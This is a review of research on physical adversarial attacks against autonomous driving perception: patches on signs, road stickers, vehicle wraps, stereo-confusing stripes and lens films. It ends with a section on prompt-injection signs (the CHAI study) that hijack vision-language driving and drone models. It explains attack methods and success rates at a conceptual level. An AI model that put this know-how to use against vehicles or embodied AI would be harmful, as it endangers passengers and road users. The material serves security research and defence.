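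The conflict between strength and concealment is clearer. The dog pictures did less than half the damage of T-SEA, and Tarchoun and colleagues' patches with limited entropy lost most of their effect. Ji and colleagues also say that patch attacks inherently trade effectiveness for stealth, although they designed their edge patches to reduce this trade-off. TPatch and L-HAWK avoid some of the conflict by being harmless most of the time, but the attacker has to direct a signal at the right car at the right moment and so loses one of the main attractions of a physical patch, being able to put it up and leave.

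The two invented designs show how printing can make it harder for a patch to both hide the sign and evade the patch detector. In Biton and colleagues' test, the detector's confidence in the stop sign was 0.17 higher with the printed patch than with the pasted one. If printing also added 0.17 to the invented scores, design A's score would be 0.27, which is low enough to hide the sign, but the patch detector would probably catch the patch. Design B's score would rise to 0.57, above the threshold of 0.5, and the car would detect the sign again.

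Real attackers may have better designs to choose from, and printing may weaken both the attack and the evidence the patch detector relies on. Designing a patch against a particular patch detector, printing it and filming it from a moving car would settle this, but none of these studies reports doing so.

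## Do printed patches fool production cars and complete driving systems?

Printed patterns have fooled the sign-recognition systems of several production cars, but a pattern that works on one car often fails on another. Even when a pattern misleads the model that processes the camera images, other parts of the driving system may prevent the error from affecting braking or steering.

### Early tests on production cars

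Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, reported what they believed was the first successful adversarial attack on a commercial sign reader. They worked at Harman, which supplies electronics to carmakers, but they knew nothing about the reader's inner workings. They designed altered speed limit signs to fool their own classifiers and relied on the attack transferring to the commercial reader. The alterations used only shades of grey, so they could pass for wear or sun damage.

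The team initially expected fewer than 5% of the designs to transfer, so they screened them before printing. They showed about 1,500 designs on a television, photographed them from 7 to 15 m away at various angles, and ran the photographs through a second classifier. About 100 fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly. The team chose by hand which of these to print at full size.

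They then drove a car past the printed signs on a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h, and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did fooled it on almost every lap.

That figure depends on what counts as success. Morgulis and colleagues counted it as a success when a sign made the sign reader freeze for about a minute, and as a failure when the reader didn't react, although an attacker trying to hide the sign would count no reaction as a success. The figure also covers only signs that had passed the screening. If the printed signs were typical of the 100 and every rejected design would have failed, only about 2.7% of the original 1,500 would have worked. An attacker can also screen designs and needs only one that works, so the experiment is better evidence of what a patient attacker could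 achieve than of how often a car misreads an adversarial sign.

The black tape test that ENISA describes came a year later and was first reported in McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), where ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems. Researchers at the security company first designed four stickers to fool their own webcam-based classifier. The stickers also caused a 2016 Tesla with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye to read a 35 mph sign as 85. The researchers gradually reduced the stickers to a single piece of tape about 5 cm long, and the system still misread the sign.

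If the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way, the Tesla could adopt the misread speed limit as its target speed. The test car began to accelerate towards 85 mph before the driver braked. A 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera did not seem vulnerable, though McAfee tested it very little.

The four stickers are evidence that an adversarial pattern can transfer to a production car. The tape changed the shape of a digit and took no algorithm to design, so it instead supports Gilmer and colleagues' argument that an attacker may not need an adversarial pattern.

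### Thirty combinations on four cars

These tests showed that printed patterns can fool a production car, but not how often published attacks do so. Wang and colleagues measured this by testing three published attacks, applied to stop signs and speed limit signs, on four car models. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack version, driving past each altered sign three times at 5 mph.

Two of the 30 combinations worked, each in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, one of four tested. No attack on a speed limit sign worked.

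One of the failed attacks, FTE (short for "Fooling the Eyes"), had earlier worked on a real car. The University of Maryland news item *Physical adversarial examples could deceive an autonomous vehicle's traffic sign recognition system* includes pictures of FTE hiding a speed limit sign from a "brand-new vehicle". In Wang and colleagues' tests, it did not work on any of the four cars. The two results are compatible, since success on one car is weak evidence that an attack will work on another.

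Three runs are too few to measure the success rate of any one combination, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge the statistical limits of their tests. An attack that works half the time has a 12.5% chance of failing three times in a row, so a few of the 28 combinations that failed could sometimes work. But the low overall rate is unlikely to be a fluke, because if all 28 had worked half the time, failure in all 84 runs would have been practically impossible.

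The six successes were also concentrated in two combinations, in which every run succeeded. If they had fallen at random among the 90 runs, the chance of this would be less than one in a million. Whether an attack works therefore seems to depend mostly on how well the pattern suits the car, not on luck during a particular pass. Morgulis and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their successful signs worked on almost every lap.

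### Patterns for models the attacker has never seen

Poor transfer between models is one likely reason for the failures. Designing a pattern against several models at once should make it more likely to work on a car's closed model.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* introduces such a method, called AdvAD. It designs one patch against several detectors, adjusting the weight of each as it does so, to keep the patch from working well on one detector but poorly on the others. The main version uses YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, leaving SSD as the only unseen detector in the test. The paper also reports the other two pairings, so each of the three detectors is left out once.

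The table gives each detector's average precision (AP) on COCO photographs against patches designed without using that detector. Software pasted a patch onto the centre of each object. The results for a plain white patch show how much of the drop in AP comes merely from covering the object.

| Detector left out of the design | AP with a white patch | AP with a patch designed on the other two |
|---|---|---|
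| YOLOv5 | 53.8 | 28.2 |
| SSD | 52.1 | 32.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 45.6 | 33.9 |

The pattern therefore lowered an unseen detector's score by 12 to 26 points more than a white patch did. Two older patches, both designed on YOLOv5 alone, left SSD with scores of 37.5 and 40.1, so designing the pattern on two detectors lowered SSD's score by a further 5 to 8 points.

The attack does transfer, but from one research model to another. All three detectors are public and look for the same everyday objects, whereas a car's sign reader may have different training data, camera and image processing. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* also shows photographs of printed patches hiding people and vehicles, but gives no success rates for them. The method may narrow the gap that Wang and colleagues found, but nobody has shown this on a production car.

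### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was another major reason for the failures. In tests lasting up to 60 seconds, three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed its position. The researchers call this spatial memorisation. It is useful in ordinary driving because a lorry may block the view of a sign that still applies.

Because of this memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. If there are n such moments and the attack fools the car at each with probability p, independently of the others, the probabilities of success are:

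- hiding: pⁿ
- appearing: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the results for ten moments.

| p | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.9% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

To hide a sign on half of all approaches, an attack would need a per-moment success rate p of about 93% if each approach has ten independent moments, and 98.9% if it has 60. Few printed patterns come close to either rate. The RP2 stickers hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 63.5% of outdoor frames, and at that rate they would hide it for all ten moments on only about 1% of approaches.

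Wang and colleagues used this asymmetry to define new measures of attack success against a whole sign-recognition system and applied them to older attacks. Most papers report the success rate per frame, but a high rate can mean almost nothing for a hiding attack on a car that keeps detected signs in memory.

But the moments are not really independent. Suppose a hiding attack works at 90% of moments on average. There are several ways to reach that average:

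- If the moments are independent, the attack hides the sign on 35% of approaches.
- If the pattern works at every moment on 90% of approaches and never on the rest, it hides the sign on 90% of them.
- If the pattern always works at the nine nearest moments but never at the furthest one, the car detects the sign at first sight and remembers it, so the attack always fails.

The second case resembles the all-or-nothing results on production cars. The third may also be common, because a distant pattern covers few pixels and loses its detail. However, a sign reader may also struggle to detect an ordinary sign from that far away, so the pattern's failure at that distance may not hurt the attacker. The outcome depends on whether the pattern starts to work before the car can detect the sign.

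The low test speed may also have made hiding attacks look weaker. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 m at 5 mph but only about two seconds at 50 km/h, so the slower car has roughly six times as many frames to detect the sign. Those extra frames are nearly identical, so they give the car much less than six times the opportunity. Driving faster also adds motion blur, which may weaken the pattern. The low speed should have helped appearing attacks.

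### A false sign that two cars detected

A later experiment had far more success with an appearing attack. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested DiffSign on cars from two leading brands. DiffSign uses a text-to-image model to produce designs that look like logos or graffiti but a sign reader detects as a particular traffic sign.

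The team tested two types of sign in different positions. They made ten passes for each scenario and cleared the car's memory of signs between runs. The attack succeeded 97% of the time.

The formula for appearing attacks makes that rate less surprising. A pattern with a 30% chance of fooling the car at each of ten independent moments will fool it at least once on 97% of passes. A car that remembers signs can therefore be very vulnerable to a false sign, even if it fails to detect that sign in most frames.

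The designs may also transfer better than those that Wang and colleagues tested. Older methods adjust pixels to suit a particular model, so the pattern may depend on that model's peculiarities. An image generator has learned what signs generally look like, so its designs may contain features that many sign-recognition systems respond to. Ma and colleagues report an average success rate of 83.3% in physical tests at different distances, angles and light levels, about 4.9 times that of an older pixel-based attack.

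This explanation makes it unclear what the experiment proves, because a design that looks enough like a stop sign to fool many sign readers may also fool people, which would make it a counterfeit sign. In a user study of NDD, an earlier attack based on an image generator, 68% of participants took the designs for real traffic signs, often because the word "STOP" or a digit was still readable. Ma and colleagues designed DiffSign to suppress such features and report that people found its designs natural and inconspicuous.

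The image generator also must have learned what the sign looks like. In one test, designs for stop signs succeeded 82.2% of the time, but designs for Chinese speed limit signs succeeded only 14.6% of the time because the generator had not learned those signs. To address this, DiffSign lets the attacker supply a reference picture or a more detailed description.

The 97% and the 6.67% come from experiments with different attacks, cars and numbers of passes, so they do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that a car's memory makes hiding attacks harder but appearing attacks easier. Two cars are a small sample, though, and a car that detects a false sign may not brake for it. Ma and colleagues studied braking only in simulation, where DiffSign caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time and the older attacks never did.

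### Hijacking the tracker

Trackers do for vehicles and pedestrians what sign memory does for signs. A tracker typically starts a track only after detecting an object in several consecutive frames, and deletes it only after the object has been missing for several more. An attack that only hides the object therefore has to succeed for a long time.

*ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this persistence. The attack first shifts the detector's box around a vehicle to one side, keeping it close enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track. The tracker then estimates that the vehicle is moving sideways. Next, the attack hides the vehicle for a few frames, during which the tracker keeps moving the track in the false direction. When the detector finds the vehicle again, the new box no longer matches the old track, and the tracker needs several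 more frames to start a new track.

Trackers often compare boxes by intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box of width w moves sideways by a distance d, this ratio is (w − d) / (w + d). In an invented example, a tracker that requires a ratio of at least 0.5 would still match a box that had moved by a third of its width, or 0.6 m for a car 1.8 m wide. At 20 frames a second, a shift of 0.6 m between two frames would mean a sideways speed of 12 m/s. A real tracker smooths its measurements and would accept only part of that speed, but even a fraction of it would soon move the track into another lane.

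A "move-out" attack can make a car's driving system misread a vehicle ahead as having left the car's lane, so the car may drive into it. A "move-in" attack can make the system misread a parked vehicle as entering the lane, so the car brakes for no reason.

On recorded driving scenes, ControlLoc succeeded in 98.1% of cases across four detectors and four trackers, and needed 2.8 frames on average. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, but for the tracker only had to know how it matches boxes.

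Ma and colleagues then mounted a 32-inch monitor on the back of a real car and filmed it from an approaching vehicle. The monitor played an advertisement with four adversarial frames inserted, one to shift the car's bounding box and three to hide the car. The team recorded five videos of each of the 72 combinations of four lateral positions, three light levels and six backgrounds. They analysed the videos with the detector and tracker from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average. It worked best on a cloudy day, at 87%, because sunlight washed out the screen and the screen caused glare at night.

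A printed sticker cannot carry out the ControlLoc attack, which needs one pattern to move the bounding box and another to hide the car. Ma and colleagues write that static patches are not capable enough. ControlLoc is a physical attack, but its results are not evidence about printed patches.

No fooled car crashed, either. Ma and colleagues tested Apollo's response in a driving simulator, where they shifted the track directly by amounts taken from their videos. The simulated car collided in 72.1% of move-out runs and stopped unnecessarily in 82.9% of move-in runs, and did neither without an attack. The paper's summary gives different rates, 72.5% for collisions and 96.3% for unnecessary stops, so the rate of unnecessary stops is especially uncertain.

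Other parts of the system counteracted some of the attacks. At low speed, the effect could wear off before the car reached the vehicle in front. When Apollo relied mainly on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, it often corrected the camera's error.

### From a wrong prediction to a wrong turn

A driving agent is a complete program that turns sensor data into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested patches against three such agents (TCP, NEAT and Rails) in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The agents came from a public competition, and the researchers did not alter the agents' code for the main tests. They designed each patch with full knowledge of the agent's vision model but could not interfere with the satellite positioning or the rest of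 the program.

One set of patches was meant to stop the vehicle, and all three agents stopped and failed to complete the route. In the test with TCP, neither a patch of random noise nor one the researchers designed without allowing for the simulator's colours and lighting had this effect. The successful patch stopped the vehicle in all three trials.

The other set was meant to steer the vehicle into the opposite lane or make it miss a turn. At first, all of these patches failed, even though some clearly changed the model's output. On a straight road, a patch made TCP's model aim left, but the vehicle did not turn left.

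Two components compensated for the error. TCP and NEAT both plan a short path and compare its direction with the next point on the route, which they get from satellite positioning. If the difference is too large, they steer towards the route point instead. A PID controller then converts the path into steering commands. It corrects the car's course according to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing, which tends to smooth out sudden or brief changes.

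To find out which component was responsible, Wong and colleagues switched off the route rule. TCP then followed the patch and left its lane. NEAT still stayed in its lane, probably because of its controller. The researchers also simulated a patch with complete control of the model by replacing the model's prediction with a constant left turn. With the rule on, both agents stayed in their lane. For TCP, the rule alone made steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

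The route rule probably cannot prevent a false stop because it only compares directions. A vehicle that stops in its lane still points the right way, and satellite positioning cannot show whether a pedestrian is in front of it. To reject a false obstacle, the agent would need other evidence that the road is clear.

The experiment tests a whole system better than most, but some of its conditions favour the attacker. The agents relied on cameras without lidar, and the researchers switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches because strong daylight bleached their colours. They tested each type of attack at only one or two locations. Wong and colleagues know of no real vehicle that uses these agents, which date from 2021 and 2022.

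Newer planners can fail differently. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four planners that turn camera images into a driving path, using recorded scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. On one recorded drive, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four. The main effect was a collision with something ahead, since the vehicles never left the road or drove the wrong way.

That result came from a single drive. When the patch had to work across all the recorded drives, the score of one of the planners, GTRS-Dense, fell by at most 3.3%. *Off the Rails* attributes this small drop to the difficulty of making one patch work everywhere, not to a robust planner, since digital attacks on the same planner did substantial damage. A patch of random texture also had a 100% success rate against one planner without changing its collision rate, so a success rate can be misleading if it does not measure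 what the vehicle does.

An attacker who can keep changing the pattern may overcome some of these obstacles. *Beyond Crash* describes JackZebra, an attack that displays patches on the back of a vehicle driving in front of the victim. The system monitors how the victim responds and updates the patch to lead the victim along a different route. In CARLA, it brought the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 pairs of original and altered routes. A printed patch cannot be updated this way, so the result is little evidence that a poster left beside the road would work.

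### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers staged every test described above. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes an article on altered road signs, but that article also describes a research demonstration. This does not rule out that someone has attacked a car with a printed pattern on a public road.

In 2020, Steve Povolny of McAfee considered such attacks "quite improbable" before truly autonomous vehicles arrived, according to Fortune (2020). Cars with driver assistance still needed an attentive driver, who could brake if the car misread a sign. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) reports Mobileye's reply that autonomous cars would not rely on cameras alone but would also use maps built from other vehicles' data. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so a driver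 is not always present to correct a misread sign.

An absence of reports would be weaker evidence that attacks are rare if people seldom recognised them. If 100 attacks took place and each had a 10% chance of being identified and reported, the chance of no reports would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or less than 0.01%. If each attack had only a 1% chance of being reported, the chance of no reports would be about 37%.

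The lower figure seems more realistic for a minor incident. Sign readers misread unaltered signs too, so a driver who sees the wrong speed limit on the display has little reason to look for a sticker. Many people who saw McAfee's tape did not notice that anyone had altered the sign. An attack that caused a serious crash would be harder to overlook, because investigators would probably examine the scene and any camera recordings.

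A lack of reports would therefore be fairly good evidence that printed patterns are not causing many serious crashes. It would be much weaker evidence that nobody has tried them, and it would not show that cars can resist them. Attackers may have had no reason to bother, or found easier ways to do harm.

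## What can paint, wraps and stickers do away from road signs?

Paint, wraps and stickers can make a driving system misjudge where its lane runs, miss another vehicle, or get the distance to an obstacle wrong. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and short demonstrations. Some of these attacks use no adversarial pattern, so they pose a different problem for patch detectors.

### The road surface

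A lane-keeping system finds the painted lines in the camera image, works out a path between them and steers along it. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attempts to hide a real lane line from a Tesla Model S and to create a false one. The researchers had broken into the car's computer to study its lane recognition, but the attacks did not require that access.

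The researchers found it hard to hide a lane line from the system. They used an optimisation algorithm to alter a line and the area around it in images from the car's camera. Large changes made the line disappear from the system's output, but smaller ones had almost no effect. Patches on a real road removed the left line from the car's display, but the researchers thought a driver would notice even the smallest version that worked. They suspected that lines were hard to hide because Tesla had trained the system on many broken and partly covered ones.

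The system's skill at recognising damaged lines may have made it easier to fool with false ones. When researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab drew three tiny squares in a camera image, the system detected a lane with high confidence. They then put a few small stickers on the ground at a junction. The car, steering itself, treated them as a continuation of its lane marking and drove into the oncoming lane. The lab demonstrated this on one car and gives no success rate. It also published Tesla's reply that a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), some of them from the same lab, continued the work on tricking lane detection.

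In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked the lane-centring system in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, on roads with ordinary lane lines. The attacker knew the system's inner workings. They disguised the adversarial pattern as dirt on a road repair. The pattern used only shades of grey, stayed darker than the lane lines and did not change the look of any line it covered.

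The pattern bends the detected lines to one side, and the car follows them. It has to fool many frames in a row, because the system limits how fast the steering can turn. Sato and colleagues calculate that one frame can move a car at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 mm, while a car on a motorway has to drift 0.735 m to leave its lane. The steering angle keeps growing for as long as the pattern works, so the car drifts faster and faster.

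The drift also changes the camera's later views. If the car moves right, the following frames show the patch from further right. The researchers therefore used a model of the car's motion to predict those views while designing the pattern.

In 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took about 0.9 seconds on average, less than the 2.5 seconds the researchers allow for a driver to react. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time.

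The researchers also tested a real car, which hit dummy obstacles in all ten runs even with automatic emergency braking switched on. They put no patch on the road and instead fed a trace of the attack into the car's system. The runs therefore show that the rest of the car did not correct the false steering, but they did not test whether a printed patch on a real road would cause it.

In Wong and colleagues' simulations, comparing the planned path with the satellite route protected two driving agents from steering attacks. That check might miss a sideways drift of 0.735 m over 25 m of road, because the car's direction changes by less than two degrees on average.

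### Other vehicles

In *Security of Camera-based Perception for Autonomous Driving under Adversarial Attack*, a 2021 workshop demonstration, DiPalma, Wang and colleagues chose the back of a box truck for their patch because a car can use a map to predict where stop signs are, but not where a truck has just stopped. They had full knowledge of the detector and designed the patch to lower the detector's confidence in detecting the truck over many frames. They tested it on Apollo in a driving simulator.

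In the simulation, the car detected the truck with a harmless patch and stopped, but it failed to detect the truck with the adversarial patch and drove into it. The harmless patch was a control, showing that covering part of the truck was not enough to hide it. The demonstration consists of videos and gives no success rate.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* that a flat patch on the back of a vehicle works only from behind and affects only a small part of a following car's distance estimate. They instead designed a pattern that covers a whole car to mislead models that estimate distance from a single camera.

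*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) extends the idea to models that use two cameras. The pattern has to mislead the model while looking consistent from both cameras, and it still worked from oblique angles. In a system test with Apollo, the vehicle kept its speed and lane and rear-ended the patterned car.

#### The patterned Toyota

In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, showed a patterned car at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. He and the video producer Donut Media had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern from his noRecognition project and driven it past a Flock surveillance camera. These fixed cameras read number plates and identify vehicles by features such as make, colour and body style. Swearingen wants to give people a way to avoid automated tracking.

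TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports Swearingen's claims that he ran about 31 million tests and that his patterns defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. He said of the test with the car, "We proved it was effective."

There is much less published evidence. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell*, the camera recorded the wrapped car in a single test but apparently did not classify it as a car. Donut Media had not yet released its video when the two outlets reported the test. A wrap that works only one time in ten could still succeed in a single test. Measuring the pattern's effect would require driving the same car past the same camera many times, with and without the wrap.

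Even a reliable result would be weak evidence about driving systems. A Flock camera covers one stretch of road from a fixed position, so a designer can tune the pattern for a narrow range of views. A car following the Yaris would have it in view for much longer and from changing distances, and its tracker could fill in missed frames. The number of open-source detectors in Swearingen's tests suggests that he looked for patterns that transfer, but the tests on four production cars showed that success on research models can be a poor predictor of success on a closed one.

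Carscoops also describes a smaller change, which again concerns surveillance rather than driving. The journalist Benn Jordan made a clear sticker that leaves a number plate readable to people but confuses plate-reading software.

### Stripes and paired cameras

Some vehicles and robots measure distance with two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in a noticeably different position in the two images, while a distant one hardly moves. The distance is

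z = f·B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras, and d is the shift in pixels between the two images, called the disparity. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and cameras 0.5 m apart, a disparity of 50 pixels means that the object is 20 m away.

To find d, the computer takes a small area of the left image and looks for the best match in the right image. Suppose the object has vertical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels. The correct match is at 50 pixels, but the stripes match just as well at 40 and 60. A match at 40 pixels puts the object 25 m away, and one at 60 puts it 16.7 m away.

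The stripes need no optimised noise because they create a real ambiguity in the two images rather than exploiting the peculiarities of a trained model. Any method that relies on matching the images has to resolve this ambiguity, and the edges of the striped area and the objects around it can help.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) announced a study by Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities. They found that simple visual patterns can fool several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one driving test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The announcement doesn't give the size of the error or a success rate.

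Rampazzi points out that the same error can happen without an attacker, since fences and other regularly spaced objects also form repeating patterns. The most direct danger in the team's example is unnecessary braking, which could cause a vehicle behind to crash. An object that seems further away than it is could be worse, because the car may brake too late.

*DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated patterns on RAFT-Stereo, a neural network that estimates distance from paired images. A small patch with simple repetition had almost no effect. It was 7 m away, and the network's estimate was 7.1 m. With gaps between the repeated elements in both directions, the estimate rose to 14.1 m.

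Xing and colleagues conclude that simple repetition creates too little ambiguity within a small patch. A small patch also leaves plenty of ordinary scenery nearby, which may help the model choose the right match. The researchers then optimised the gaps and texture together, and the resulting patch also misled an Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera. The basic error therefore doesn't require optimisation, but optimisation can make it larger and more reliable.

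Optimizing a patch pixel by pixel can make it too specific to the model it was designed against. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, designed patches this way against each of nine stereo models and tried them on the other eight. Transfer was poor in 85% to 100% of the 72 model pairs, depending on which stage of the matching process the patch targeted.

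Their alternative, PatchHunter, searches about 44,000 combinations of simple visual features, such as shape, colour, brightness and repetition, instead of adjusting individual pixels. It learns from each trial which combinations disturb a model most. The patterns it found for different models had much in common, including repeated blocks and clear textures. Some patterns found for one model also worked against another where all the pixel-by-pixel patches had failed, probably because the patterns disrupt assumptions that stereo models share.

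The researchers also tested PatchHunter on a small ground vehicle with industrial stereo cameras. In poor light, the model's disparity estimates were wrong for more than 40% of the pixels on the patch, while patches designed pixel by pixel had almost no effect. A pixel counts as wrong if its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%. In the example above, an error of that size could place an object at 21.3 m instead of 20 m. A high error rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a car would have hit the patch.

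### A wall painted as a road

In March 2025, the engineer and video maker Mark Rober published *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?*, in which he drove a Tesla towards a foam wall with a picture of the road ahead on it. The Tesla was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, and went through the wall, while a second car, equipped with lidar, stopped. This staged test of one Tesla shows that the error can happen, but not how often.

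A painted scene can also fool a camera without adversarial noise. A single camera records the direction and colour of incoming light, but not how far it has travelled. From the right position and in the right light, a good enough picture of a road produces nearly the same image as the road. If the two images were identical, no software could tell them apart from that frame alone.

The illusion weakens as the car moves. Suppose the wall is 40 m away and shows a tree painted to look 100 m away. After the car has driven 10 m, a real tree would look 11% larger, because its distance has fallen from 100 m to 90 m. The painted tree looks 33% larger, because the wall is now only 30 m away. Software that compares frames could detect the difference, but it would have to do so early enough for the car to brake.

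Paired cameras should detect the wall more easily, since the disparity at every point on it corresponds to 40 m. Stripes disrupt the matching between two images, while a painted road exploits the lack of distance information in a single image.

### The camera itself

A sticker on the lens can affect everything the camera sees. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small dots on transparent film and put it over a camera lens. The dots are far too close to be in focus, so each becomes a faint, blurry spot. Its effect on a pixel is roughly

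new = (1 − α)·old + α·dot

where α is how opaque the spot is at that pixel. If α is 0.3, a dot with a brightness of 50 changes a pixel from 200 to 155.

The attacker cannot draw fine detail this way and can only choose the colours and positions of the spots. But in videos of real objects, the stickers made an image classifier give the intended wrong label 52% of the time on average. The test covered five pairs of true and false labels, such as a keyboard labelled as a computer mouse. Li and colleagues did not test a vehicle, and their model only had to label the main object in the picture.

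*The Translucent Patch* applied the idea to object detectors and driving scenes. The researchers printed a film with several blurry ovals, stuck it on a camera and pointed it at a screen. The film lowered the average precision for stop signs by 42.27%, almost the same as the 42.47% drop in simulation, while the detector still found nearly 80% of other objects. Unlike a poster, a lens sticker stays at the same distance and angle from the camera as the car moves.

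The same paper includes a cruder experiment on a Tesla Model X, with plain coloured film over the front camera. With cyan film, the car's display showed a red traffic light as green, and with red film, the car failed to detect a stop sign. The change in colour was enough to cause these errors without any pattern on the film. The researchers present this as a proof of concept and did not measure how often it worked.

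Researchers from Munich presented another attack of this kind at the USENIX VehicleSec conference in August 2026, in *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*. In *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, Laskov (2026) writes that the attacker puts a particular tape over the camera or lidar sensor. He notes that both can be reached from outside the car and that owners rarely check them for tape. His short account gives no success rate.

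All these attacks require someone to touch the victim's car, but they can then affect that car wherever it goes.

### What a patch detector would miss

Some patch detectors search for areas of high entropy, and stripes have low entropy. An area that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as the plain part of the sign in the earlier example and far below the patch's 4 bits, so Jedi would probably not detect it.

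Gradient smoothing might detect the stripes at some distances. Each stripe in the stereo example is 5 pixels wide at 20 m, so a block 15 pixels wide contains three edges. On the scale used earlier, a jump from black to white scores 0.75, so the block averages 0.15, above the threshold of 0.1. At 10 m the stripes are twice as wide and the block contains only one or two edges. It then averages at most 0.1, so the method would leave the stripes unchanged when the car is closer. At 20 m, the method would also darken an ordinary fence with the same spacing.

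Training on more examples helps only if the harmful patterns differ from harmless ones. A detector trained to flag stripes would also flag railings, shutters and pedestrian crossings. The problem is worse for a painted road, because DIFFender and NutNet look for areas that do not resemble ordinary scenery, and a convincing picture of a road does. A lane sticker may likewise look just like worn road marking. These are predictions based on how the detectors work, not test results.

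The Florida team instead changed the distance software itself. For conventional algorithms, the new version detects repeated patterns and avoids selecting a wrong match. This should help with both a projected checkerboard and an ordinary fence, because the software looks for the ambiguity that causes the error, whether or not someone intended it. It would not help a single camera facing a painted wall, because the distance information itself is missing.

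## Are driving systems that read text more exposed to printed signs?

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. A conventional sign reader chooses from a fixed list of signs, so it normally cannot interpret a card printed with the word "Proceed". A vision-language model can read the card and may take it into account when deciding what the car should do.

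In DriveLM, a research system of this kind, the model receives six photographs from cameras around the car and a series of questions about which objects matter, how they are moving, what they will do next and which actions would be safe. The answers lead to a command such as "brake" or "turn left". Developers hope that such reasoning will help in rare situations that the training data didn't cover.

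### How words in the scene become instructions

The model converts both the photographs and the developer's questions into lists of numbers and processes them together, but those numbers contain no reliable record of who wrote which words. An attacker on the road needs only a sign to exploit this. Chatbots have the same weakness, known as prompt injection, when text in a web page or document overrides what the user asked for.

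Text can mislead a model without giving it an order. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark called SCAM, in which misleading words in a picture lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

### Signs that give orders

In *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs to make such models give a command the attacker chooses. Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine. The attacker can put up a sign, knows the questions the system sends to its model, and can send the model test images, but cannot see the model's inner workings.

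A second language model generates short phrases, tests them on the target model and uses the results to generate better ones. A program then searches for a combination of phrase and sign colours that works across many pictures of the scene.

Burbano and colleagues tried this on driving, drone tracking and drone landing. For driving, they pasted signs into real street photographs and ran DriveLM on them. In a typical scene, pedestrians are crossing and the car should brake, but the attacker wants it to proceed or turn. In the tracking task, a drone looks for a police car and the attacker wants it to pick an ordinary one. In the landing task, a drone must choose an empty roof over a crowded one. The drone pictures came from a simulator.

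The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted on pictures that weren't used to design the signs. GPT-4o is a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 is a smaller one that anyone can download.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
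| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |

The columns without a sign matter most for InternVL2.5, which gave the attacker's answer in a third of the driving scenes even when no sign was present. Adding the sign raised that by only 18 percentage points, and both figures varied widely between runs. GPT-4o reads text better and was easier to hijack. Burbano and colleagues suggest that it can still make out the text when the sign's design doesn't suit the picture.

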